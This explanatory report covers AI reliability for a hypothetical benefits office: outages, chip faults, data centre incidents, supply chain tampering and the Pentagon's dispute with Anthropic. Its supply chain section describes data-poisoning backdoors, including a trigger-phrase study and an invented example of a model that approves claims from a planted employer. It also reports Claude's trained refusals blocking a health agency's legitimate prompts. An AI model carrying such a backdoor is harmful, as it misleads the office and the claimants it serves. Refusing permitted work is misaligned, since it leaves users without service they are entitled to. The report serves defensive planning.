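During an outage of a few hours, the vendor could switch to a second model supplier. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and recommend using one as a backup for another. In their data, however, ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of days overall. This may be due to chance, or to both services failing more often on weekdays, but it is too early to assume independence, especially where both suppliers rent from the same cloud. A second model also reads pay slips differently, so switching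 changes the product's behaviour. The vendor should test the backup on the same claims as the main model and send it a few real claims each week to check that the connection still works.

A simpler system may be safer. Wu found that on the day of an eight-hour AI outage, about a third fewer operators of automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain released a new one, while programs already running traded as usual. The operators had evidently used AI to help write their programs but did not need it to run them. The office could likewise use AI to help write, in advance, an ordinary program that checks typed-in income against the limit. During an outage, this program could approve the simplest claims and leave the rest for a person.

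Manual work remains the last resort, and the office should know how many claims its staff can decide by hand. If 500 claims arrive each working day and caseworkers can decide 150 by hand, a one-day outage leaves 350 waiting. If the office can handle 570 a day once the agent returns, it reduces the backlog by 70 a day and clears it in five working days. That delay is tolerable if staff take the urgent claims first, which they can only do if the list of urgent claims is stored outside the agent.

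Staff who rely on an AI agent may become less able to decide claims unaided. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. But those workers had still been handling the conversations themselves. A caseworker who has spent a year approving an agent's recommendations might be slower than before the agent was introduced. The office can easily check by switching the agent off for one morning every few months and counting the claims staff decide.

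## Reliability of chips, data centres and power

The benefits office can also lose its agent because of a fault in a chip, a building or the electricity supply. A single AI chip is fairly dependable. If faults interrupt its work every 50,000 hours on average, it runs for almost six years between interruptions. But developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and each chip needs the others' results before it can continue, so a fault in one usually stops them all. If faults are independent,

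time between interruptions of the job = time between interruptions of one chip ÷ number of chips

A job on 16,384 chips therefore stops every 50,000 ÷ 16,384 hours, or about every three hours.

Chip crashes are mostly a problem for training, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips. If each copy of the agent's model needs eight chips, a fault interrupts a given copy about every 260 days, and the laboratory can send requests to another copy while that one is down.

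### Failure rates in practice

The 50,000-hour figure is close to what Meta recorded when it trained the language model Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. It attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time, because software handled nearly all the restarts.

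Failure rates vary a lot, even within one company. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 months of records from two Meta clusters that used an older Nvidia chip, the A100. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller had 2.34. Each server had eight chips, so at those rates a job on 16,384 chips would stop every 1.8 hours on the larger cluster and every five hours on the smaller one. Both clusters had the same owner and kind of chip, so the difference probably comes from how people used and maintained them.

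Newer chips can be less reliable in some respects. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), Cui, Patke and colleagues compared A100 chips with the newer H100s in a university supercomputer. Memory errors were about three times as frequent per H100 as per A100, but other critical parts of the chip were more reliable. The researchers estimate that a larger system would need about 5% spare capacity to cover failures.

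### How often to save

To avoid starting again after every fault, developers regularly save the state of the training run, which engineers call checkpointing. Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a fault. If a save takes C minutes, the job saves every τ minutes and faults come every M minutes on average, then

share of time lost ≈ C ÷ τ + τ ÷ (2M)

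The 2 is there because a fault strikes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

best interval = √(2 × C × M)

With a two-minute save and three hours between faults, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes.

| Interval between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
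| 5 minutes | 40% | 1% | 41% |
| 27 minutes | 7% | 7% | 15% |
| 60 minutes | 3% | 17% | 20% |

These are percentages of useful training time, rounded separately, and they exclude restart time. At the best interval between saves, the total loss is √(2C ÷ M). To keep it below 10% with three hours between faults, a save has to take less than 54 seconds. Many systems therefore copy the state into nearby memory within seconds and write it to permanent storage while training continues.

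Faster saving becomes essential as jobs grow. Kokolis and colleagues project that a job on 131,072 chips would stop every 14 minutes at the larger cluster's failure rate. If each save takes two minutes, the formula gives a loss of more than 50%. The formula is only a rough guide when faults are that frequent, but such a job would clearly need a different approach.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes hardware faults that interrupted training several times an hour. The system dropped the affected group of chips and continued training at about 97% of full speed while that group recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the system had waited for replacement machines. Google's chips spent 93.4% of the run computing.

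### Wrong results without an error

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. It is harder to notice than a crash, which makes the service unavailable for a while, because everything appears to work normally. Suppose a program correctly works out that a claimant earns 867 dollars a month, and a faulty circuit then flips the binary digit worth 1,024. The recorded income becomes 1,891 dollars, which is over the 1,500 dollar limit, so the program wrongly refuses the claim.

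In training, a corrupted number can spread from one chip to others, because chips combine their results after each step. The damage also gets into later saved copies of the model, so developers may have to restart from a copy saved hours earlier. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that had failed an operator's hardware tests. Most of the errors in single calculations were small, but the models trained on faulty machines gradually drifted away from those trained on healthy ones. Some runs on faulty machines also had sudden jumps in training loss, a measure of the model's error.

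The most direct way to detect corruption is to run the same computation twice. If two chips give different results, at least one is wrong, and repeating the computation on a third can show which. This doubles the computation required, so developers usually repeat only suspicious steps. The software must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives identical results on healthy hardware. Otherwise, harmless rounding differences will look like faults. Repeating a step on the same chip can miss a defect that produces the same wrong answer every time.

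A check that takes less computation uses simple arithmetic. Suppose a chip has to calculate 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28 and 4 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 26. It can also add up the multipliers (2 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 1 = 4) and calculate 6 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 54, which should equal 28 + 26. If a fault turns the 28 into 20, the totals no longer match. In a large calculation, one extra row of multipliers can check thousands of others, although it may miss errors as small as those from rounding.

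During the Gemini 2.5 training run, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and about 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The true rate could be higher, since a corrupted step that looked normal would not have been repeated. Google says it usually identified a faulty chip within minutes, whereas in earlier runs this could take many hours.

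In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta found a similar rate for Llama 3, attributing six of the interruptions to silent corruption, or one every nine days. Neither of these older figures is comparable with Google's later one, which counts steps and comes from a more sensitive check.

There is much less public evidence about models in daily use. Meta's *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) reports that about one device in 1,000 is faulty. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found 3.6 faulty processors in 10,000 among more than a million ordinary processors at Alibaba. Both figures count defective devices, which may give wrong results only rarely.

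As an invented example, suppose one server in 1,000 is defective and corrupts 1% of its answers. If the office's agent calls the model about 50,000 times a month, about 50 calls reach the defective server, and the office gets about one corrupted answer every two months. Misread pay slips are a much larger problem, causing 20 wrongful refusals a month. But the corrupted answer would be harder to put right on appeal, because anyone who reran the claim on a healthy server would get the correct result and might never learn why the original was wrong.

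### Fires, power failures and attacks

A fault in a data centre can stop thousands of chips at once. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* draws on the Energy Incident Register, a public database. According to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), the register listed eight incidents worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 as of October.

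If the underlying rate had been the same in 2024 and 2025, a split as uneven as eight and 20 incidents would occur only about 4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Growth in the number of data centres is not enough to explain the rise either. The number of sites would have had to grow 2.5-fold in a year to keep incidents per site level, and a large data centre can easily take longer than that to build. But new sites are often bigger and hold more batteries and generators, so incidents per megawatt may have grown less than incidents per site.

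The most likely alternative is that the register has become better at finding incidents. It relies on published reports, and news outlets now cover data centres much more closely. The Energy Incident Register's *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026) shows how quickly an entry can appear. It is labelled "provisional", which means that the register published it from first reports and will recheck it as more sources become available.

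Later additions soon raised the total from 93 incidents to 174, but incidents since the start of 2024 rose only from 47 to 50. The average for 2010 to 2023 therefore rose from about three a year to nine, which reduced the apparent long-term increase from fivefold to twofold. The additions have less effect on the increase from 2024 to 2025. Even if all three recent additions belonged to 2024, the count would still have risen from 11 that year to 20 in 2025.

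ServerNews also reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, found that they have become markedly more resilient over the past five years, although failures now cost more and take longer to fix. The average site may have become safer while the number and size of sites grew, so the register alone is weak evidence that a typical data centre has become more dangerous.

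Backup equipment can cause incidents. Of the original 93 incidents, 22 involved battery rooms or uninterruptible power supplies, which supply electricity for the first few minutes of a power cut, and 15 involved backup generators. A fire can destroy records as well as interrupt a service. A fire in South Korea destroyed 858 terabytes of government data that had no backup. A benefits office that lost its data this way might have no evidence of who was entitled to what.

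Data centres also face deliberate attacks. In 2021 a Texas man, Seth Pendley, pleaded guilty in a US federal court to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. In March 2026 Amazon's cloud division said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Cloud companies often keep a customer's backup in a second building nearby, which helps if one building catches fire, but a war can damage both. The office's vendor should know whether it could restore the agent and its records in another region.

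### Equipment worn by power swings

AI training can also wear out the equipment that supplies its electricity. Thousands of chips calculate at full power, pause together to exchange results or save their progress, then start again. Grattafiori and colleagues observed that this could instantly change a data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts.

Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that rapid swings in power demand are shortening the life of cooling systems, generators and batteries, and causing some to malfunction. Amber Villegas-Williamson of the Uptime Institute compares the effect to over-revving a car engine. Shannon Miller of Mainspring Energy, which works on power projects for data centres, told Malik that half the demand of a one-gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds. Miller has a commercial interest in the problem,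 but the mechanism is plausible. A battery that smooths one swing every five seconds goes through 17,280 partial cycles a day, whereas an ordinary backup battery spends most of its life fully charged.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compares several remedies for swings in power demand. Software can give the chips extra work during pauses, which keeps demand steady but wastes electricity. The chips can raise and lower their power more gradually, or the site can install batteries designed for constant use. Each remedy adds cost, and a company that expects to replace its chips within a few years may prefer to accept some wear on them.

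### The Virginia disconnection

On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts from the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, called it the largest such event in its history. Similar events in the same area in July 2024 and February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts each.

*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides, includes preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. At 7:56 a.m., a wire on a 230,000-volt line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. Automatic switches isolated the line within a twentieth of a second, as they should. They then tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared, which is also normal, but each attempt failed.

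About 24 seconds after the line first opened, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, although the grid was still supplying them. The loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, and just over a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the overall fall in demand.) The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, reached 60.092. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

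PJM reported no significant effect on the grid's reliability. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, still thought the data centres should have stayed connected, because the grid had cleared the fault normally. Wharton names their response to voltage changes as the likely cause. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory grid standards, found in its *Incident Review* (2025) of the 2024 event that some data centres counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. In 2026 the failed line tripped four times in 21 seconds, so the same settings would explain the first wave.

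Switching early protects a single data centre with little downside, and its customers probably noticed nothing. The benefits office's agent would have kept working. But because dozens of sites used the same settings, PJM's whole system lost 3.8% of its demand in about a minute. These data centres run all kinds of computing, so AI may not have accounted for most of the load, although it is a major reason such loads are growing.

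### New rules for data centres on the grid

Six days before the event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered new standards. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file a first set and until 1 March 2027 to file a plan for the rest. Until then, NERC's standards did not apply to data centres.

*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed rules would cover computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100,000 volts or more. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). While that process continues, NERC has relied on alerts and guidance. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC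 as saying these will start to reduce the risk "right away".

NERC's first set of standards would probably not have prevented the Virginia event. Wharton's slides describe requirements for connecting computing sites and for supplying the data that grid planners need to model them, but no minimum for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. Wharton expects NERC to add one in 2027.

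Regional grid operators are moving faster. A draft from PJM (2026) would make ride-through a condition of connection for large computing sites that enter its planning process from 1 November 2026. MISO, another grid operator, has proposed its own requirements, described in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026). Texas already has a standard, and the first sites built to it are about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, who runs an energy company, argues that firm rules need not slow construction. The Texas sites have not yet experienced a serious fault.

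PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar equipment, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines to prevent this. Changing the settings is likely to be cheapest before a site opens, so David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, wants the requirements in place before the new load arrives.

Ride-through rules will not help if there is too little electricity. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator that modelled PJM's supply under continued data centre growth. In the worst case, PJM would run short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the level it plans for. A large data centre could run on its generators through a shortage of a few hours. The county benefits office may not have one, in which case its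 staff could not open a claim even if the agent was still running.

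## Supply chain dependence and tampering

A data centre can replace a faulty chip only if somebody will sell it another, and a benefits office depends in the same way on the suppliers of its agent's model and software. "Supply chain risk" can refer to three different problems. Supply may stop, for example because the laboratory goes out of business. Somebody may have tampered with what arrives, as with the fake PyTorch component in 2022. Or the supplier may keep control that the customer does not want it to have, such as the power to forbid certain uses.

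The remedies for dependence and tampering differ and can conflict. A second model supplier protects the office if the first one fails, but it adds another company whose software could contain something harmful. A copy of the model that the laboratory cannot access protects the office from unwanted changes but also blocks fixes.

### From chip design to the cloud

An AI chip passes through several companies before the office's agent can use it. The percentages in the table are 2025 estimates by the market research firms TrendForce (fabrication), Counterpoint (memory) and Synergy Research Group (cloud). The fabrication and cloud figures cover all kinds of computing, not just AI.

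| Stage | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia for most AI chips; also Google, Amazon and AMD |
| Lithography | Machines use light to print the circuit pattern on silicon | ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips |
| Fabrication | Factories build up the circuits layer by layer | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking |
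| Memory | Stacked memory chips hold the data that the processor is using | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% |
| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory on one base | Mostly TSMC |
| Cloud | Companies install the chips and rent out computing time | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |

How quickly an interruption reaches the office depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. If ASML stopped shipping machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and the office might notice nothing for a year or more. The office would notice a failure of its cloud region within minutes. Customers therefore get the most warning of an interruption at the most concentrated stage, but the warning is of limited use because a rival to ASML would probably take many years to build.

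Chip makers have suppliers of their own. Plexal and GCSCC describe a 2018 malware attack on TSMC that exploited weaknesses at an outside IT provider through software updates.

Memory became a bottleneck in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips. According to Micron, it takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity. As manufacturers shifted production towards AI data centres, ordinary memory became scarce, and phones and computers became more expensive. A benefits office replacing its caseworkers' computers in 2026 was competing with AI data centres for memory. Micron had already announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. Supply cannot catch up quickly because new factories take years to build.

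Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is one company's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For high-bandwidth memory, the 2025 shares give

62² + 21² + 17² = 3,844 + 441 + 289 = 4,574

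This is about as concentrated as a market with 2.2 equal companies (10,000 ÷ 4,574).

The measure leaves out how easily other suppliers could replace one that stopped production. If SK Hynix stopped, Micron and Samsung would have to raise their combined output by 163% (62 ÷ 38) to fill the gap. The measure also leaves out location. SK Hynix and Samsung, which together hold 79% of the market, are both headquartered in South Korea.

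The score can be misleading for a single customer. In one hypothetical market, a company has 90% of sales, but ten rivals with 1% each make an identical product and could expand within a week. In another, five companies have 20% each, but their products work so differently that the office's vendor would need six months to rewrite its software to switch. The first market scores 8,110 and the second 2,000, yet the vendor is at much greater risk in the second. If its supplier there gives three months' notice, the office goes without the service for the remaining three months of the rewrite.

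The vendor should therefore estimate, for each supplier, how long a replacement would take and how long the vendor could operate without one. Financial regulators now consider how replaceable a technology supplier is when they decide which suppliers are critical. Changing suppliers is at least sometimes possible. In the small survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of respondents said their organisations had changed vendors over problems with trust or compliance.

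### Poisoned data, models and packages

Tampering is harder to notice than a supply interruption because the system usually keeps working. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data that a model learns from. New Zealand's NCSC describes two kinds of damage in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance released jointly by agencies in eight countries. Poisoned data can make a model worse in general or teach it to respond wrongly to one specific feature. A backdoor is a hidden response of the second kind, and the model behaves normally until a trigger appears.

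Suppose somebody plants documents that teach the model to treat any pay slip from one made-up employer as proof of eligibility. The office then tests the agent on 1,000 old claims, and the agent passes because none of them mentions that employer.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many documents a data-poisoning attack needs. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion adjustable weights, from scratch and hid poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, but with 100 the attack did not work reliably.

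Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so on that assumption, poisoning it would have taken more than 5,000 documents. Yet 250 were enough, though they made up only 0.00016% of its training text. A bigger training set therefore gives much less protection than expected, and almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web.

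Getting them into a developer's training data is harder, because developers filter what they collect. Producing gibberish is also a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The study leaves open whether the number stays so low for much larger models, or for subtler behaviour such as approving particular claims.

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. Developers often build on pre-trained models that others share online. Some common file formats can hold program code as well as the model's weights, and the code may run as soon as someone loads the file. New Zealand's NCSC cites 2025 research in which malicious files of this kind still got past the security checks of popular sharing platforms. Formats that contain only weights prevent this attack and, according to the NCSC, rarely have significant downsides.

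These measures do not help if the weights themselves are harmful. An attacker could download a free model, train it briefly on a few hundred bad examples and upload it again under a similar name. The guidance also warns that attackers can hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software does not usually look, and have another program reassemble them.

Software packages are probably the easiest target, because most AI products install dozens of them. Some attackers upload a fake package with the same name as a real one hosted elsewhere, and the installer fetches the fake, as happened with torchtriton. Others take over the real package. In March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a free package that lets software use many companies' models through a single interface. The added code collected passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's maintainers believed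 the attackers had got in through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that the project ran on its own code. The main Python repository blocked the tampered versions within hours. If the benefits office's vendor had installed one before then, the attackers could have obtained the keys that its agent uses to reach the model and perhaps the office's records.

### What signatures and inventories can detect

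A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. A digital signature also proves that the holder of a secret key approved that exact file. If somebody swaps the vendor's text-conversion package during download, the check fails and the software can block the installation.

Both methods compare a file with what its publisher released. As New Zealand's NCSC points out, they cannot reveal changes made before publication. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into a software update before the company signed it, and the update gave them a way into thousands of networks. The LiteLLM attackers published through the project's own account, so the tampered versions looked official.

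A provenance record describes who made a component, what it was made from and how. For a package, it can link the published file to public source code and to the computer that built it. The tampered LiteLLM versions apparently had no matching release in the project's source code, so a vendor that required this link could have rejected them. Records that track every change to a dataset since its creation are still at an early stage.

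An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components, such as models, datasets and packages, along with their versions. When news of a bad package breaks, a vendor can search its inventories and learn within minutes which systems contain the package. Without them, engineers have to check each system by hand.

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A file that changed after its publisher signed it | Earlier tampering, or a thief using the publisher's key |
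| Provenance record | A package that does not match its source code | Harmful material already in the source |
| Bill of materials | Every system with a component known to be bad | Harm that nobody has reported, and unlisted components |

None of these tools can detect a backdoor that a model picked up from poisoned web pages without its developer's knowledge. The file would be the one the developer released, with a valid signature, and the inventory might correctly list "web pages collected up to 2025" among the training data.

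Finding such a backdoor requires examining the model itself. New Zealand's NCSC suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers, because a compromised model's answers may differ from the others'. The comparison works only if some input contains the trigger, so the vendor would have to run a second model on live claims as well as old ones. Even then, the comparison may fail if both models learned from the same poisoned pages. Pruning or retraining a model can disrupt hidden malware, but often makes the model perform worse.

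Users of ordinary software can also rebuild a program from its published parts and check that the result is identical. Checking a large model this way would require repeating its whole training, which the office's vendor could not afford, and harmless rounding differences could prevent an exact match.

Two cheaper precautions would have helped against the LiteLLM attack. A vendor that waits a week before installing routine updates would not have installed the bad versions, which were available only for hours. It should install urgent security fixes without this wait, because delaying them leaves a known vulnerability open. The vendor can also restrict what each package can reach, so that a package that converts photographs to text cannot access payment records. These restrictions make sense even for a library with formally proved security properties, because the proof does not cover a file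 that an attacker substitutes for the library.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic, which had openly limited what customers could do with its model Claude, a "supply chain risk". US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

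In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

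The president's order interrupted supply to civilian agencies as well as the military. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Staff there lost access even though no model, chip or data centre had failed.

The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's terms gave it an "operational veto". He also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, argued that a company cannot expect to benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

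Anthropic replied with evidence about how the Pentagon's version of Claude works. Once the company has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users type. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before approving it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. One prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

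The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and warned instead that the company might sabotage a future version.

Challenges under the two laws go through different courts, which reached opposite results. The table also draws on the appeals court's opinion, D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes later parts of that opinion.

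| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | "an adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Do openly stated limits count? | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, and a good motive makes no difference |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
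| Could the company respond too late? | Yes, it had a right to be heard first | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagree more about the facts than about what the laws mean. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. The California court noted that a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if the company were a dangerous saboteur. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to occasions when restrictions trained into Claude stopped it from doing what government users asked.

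Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it is listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Burke Kappler makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

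The majority's best argument is that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever. This dependence is real, but the Pentagon would have it with any company that develops models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Any model that replaces Claude will probably be a black box too. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Excluding the company may spare the Pentagon arguments over contract terms during an operation, but it does not make the Pentagon's AI more predictable.

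Another question is who should bear the burden of uncertainty while the courts decide. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C.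 Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

### Who gains from a supplier's control

A supplier's restriction can make a system less useful to its customer but safer for other people. Suppose the laboratory's terms require a caseworker to review each claim before the office refuses it. If the agent recommends 3,000 refusals a month and each review takes 15 minutes, caseworkers spend 750 hours a month on reviews. Those refusals include the 20 households that the agent wrongly rejects because it misreads their pay slips. If caseworkers catch 80% of such errors, 16 of these households, which never agreed to the contract, get their money on time.

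A supplier's limit on how the agent may be used makes the agent less reliable if the office didn't know about the limit beforehand. If the contract lists a forbidden use, the office can plan around it or choose another supplier, and a refusal is not a failure, because the limit was one of the stated conditions. But if the office discovers the limit only when claims stop being processed, it has the same problem as in an outage.

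The way a supplier enforces a limit also affects whether customers can keep working. Breaking a contract term may have legal consequences, but the software keeps running. A model trained to refuse certain requests stops the work, and it can stop legitimate work by mistake. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble requests for help with a weapon. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Such refusals may also protect the public when someone does want help with a weapon.

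Live controls give a supplier the most power. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene while a customer is using it. The Pentagon's version only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. If the benefits office's vendor uses a commercial model over the internet, the office is more exposed to its supplier than the Pentagon was and has much less bargaining power. But the laboratory can also use its access to fix a weakness that would let a hidden instruction redirect claimants' payments.

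Customers can plan around a fixed rule more easily than around a supplier's discretion. Michael complained that during negotiations, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its prohibitions. An exception could be valuable in an emergency, but a customer cannot rely on a function that may depend on reaching the supplier and getting its approval.

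Restrictions protect outsiders only if the customer cannot easily switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one of them can do the same work without the restriction, Anthropic's refusal only delays the disputed uses until the Pentagon switches. Dependence on a supplier makes interruptions dangerous, but it also makes the supplier's limits effective. A supplier that is hard to replace could impose limits that serve only itself, such as forbidding customers to publish the errors they find.

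The remaining disagreement is about whether the law already protects the people affected. Thayer argues that those most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war, and company executives are not accountable to voters. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If the law protects people well enough, a supplier's extra limits mainly add uncertainty for the customer. If it doesn't, those limits may be the only protection until legislators act. That is a reason to accept some inconvenience, but not to let the supplier change the rules without notice.

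The benefits office could ask for a complete list of forbidden uses before it signs, advance notice of any additions, and enough time to switch if it cannot accept them. The laboratory could still refuse harmful work, and the office would have time to arrange for caseworkers to take over.

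## How component failures combine

The value of any backup depends on how often it fails at the same time as the thing it replaces. For example, caseworkers can take over when the agent stops, but not if the power cut that stopped it has also shut their office.

### Chains and backups

The office's agent works only when the model, the vendor's software and the cloud all work. Suppose each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, which means that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. All three are then working

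0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 = 98.5% of the time

The agent is down for about 131 hours a year, although each supplier can truthfully report only 44.

A backup has the opposite effect. If the vendor can use either of two model suppliers, the agent loses its model only when both are down, which is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year

This multiplication is valid only if the suppliers really do fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once through something they share, such as a cloud region or a faulty update. Engineers often model it by splitting each component's downtime into a shared part and a separate part. If each component is down for a share u of the time, and a fraction β (beta) of that downtime has a common cause, then

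share of time both are down ≈ β × u + ((1 − β) × u)²

| Arrangement (each component available 99.5% of the time) | Downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One component | 44 hours |
| Three that must all work, independent | 131 hours |
| Two backups, independent | 13 minutes |
| Two backups, 1% of downtime shared | 39 minutes |
| Two backups, 10% of downtime shared | 4.6 hours |
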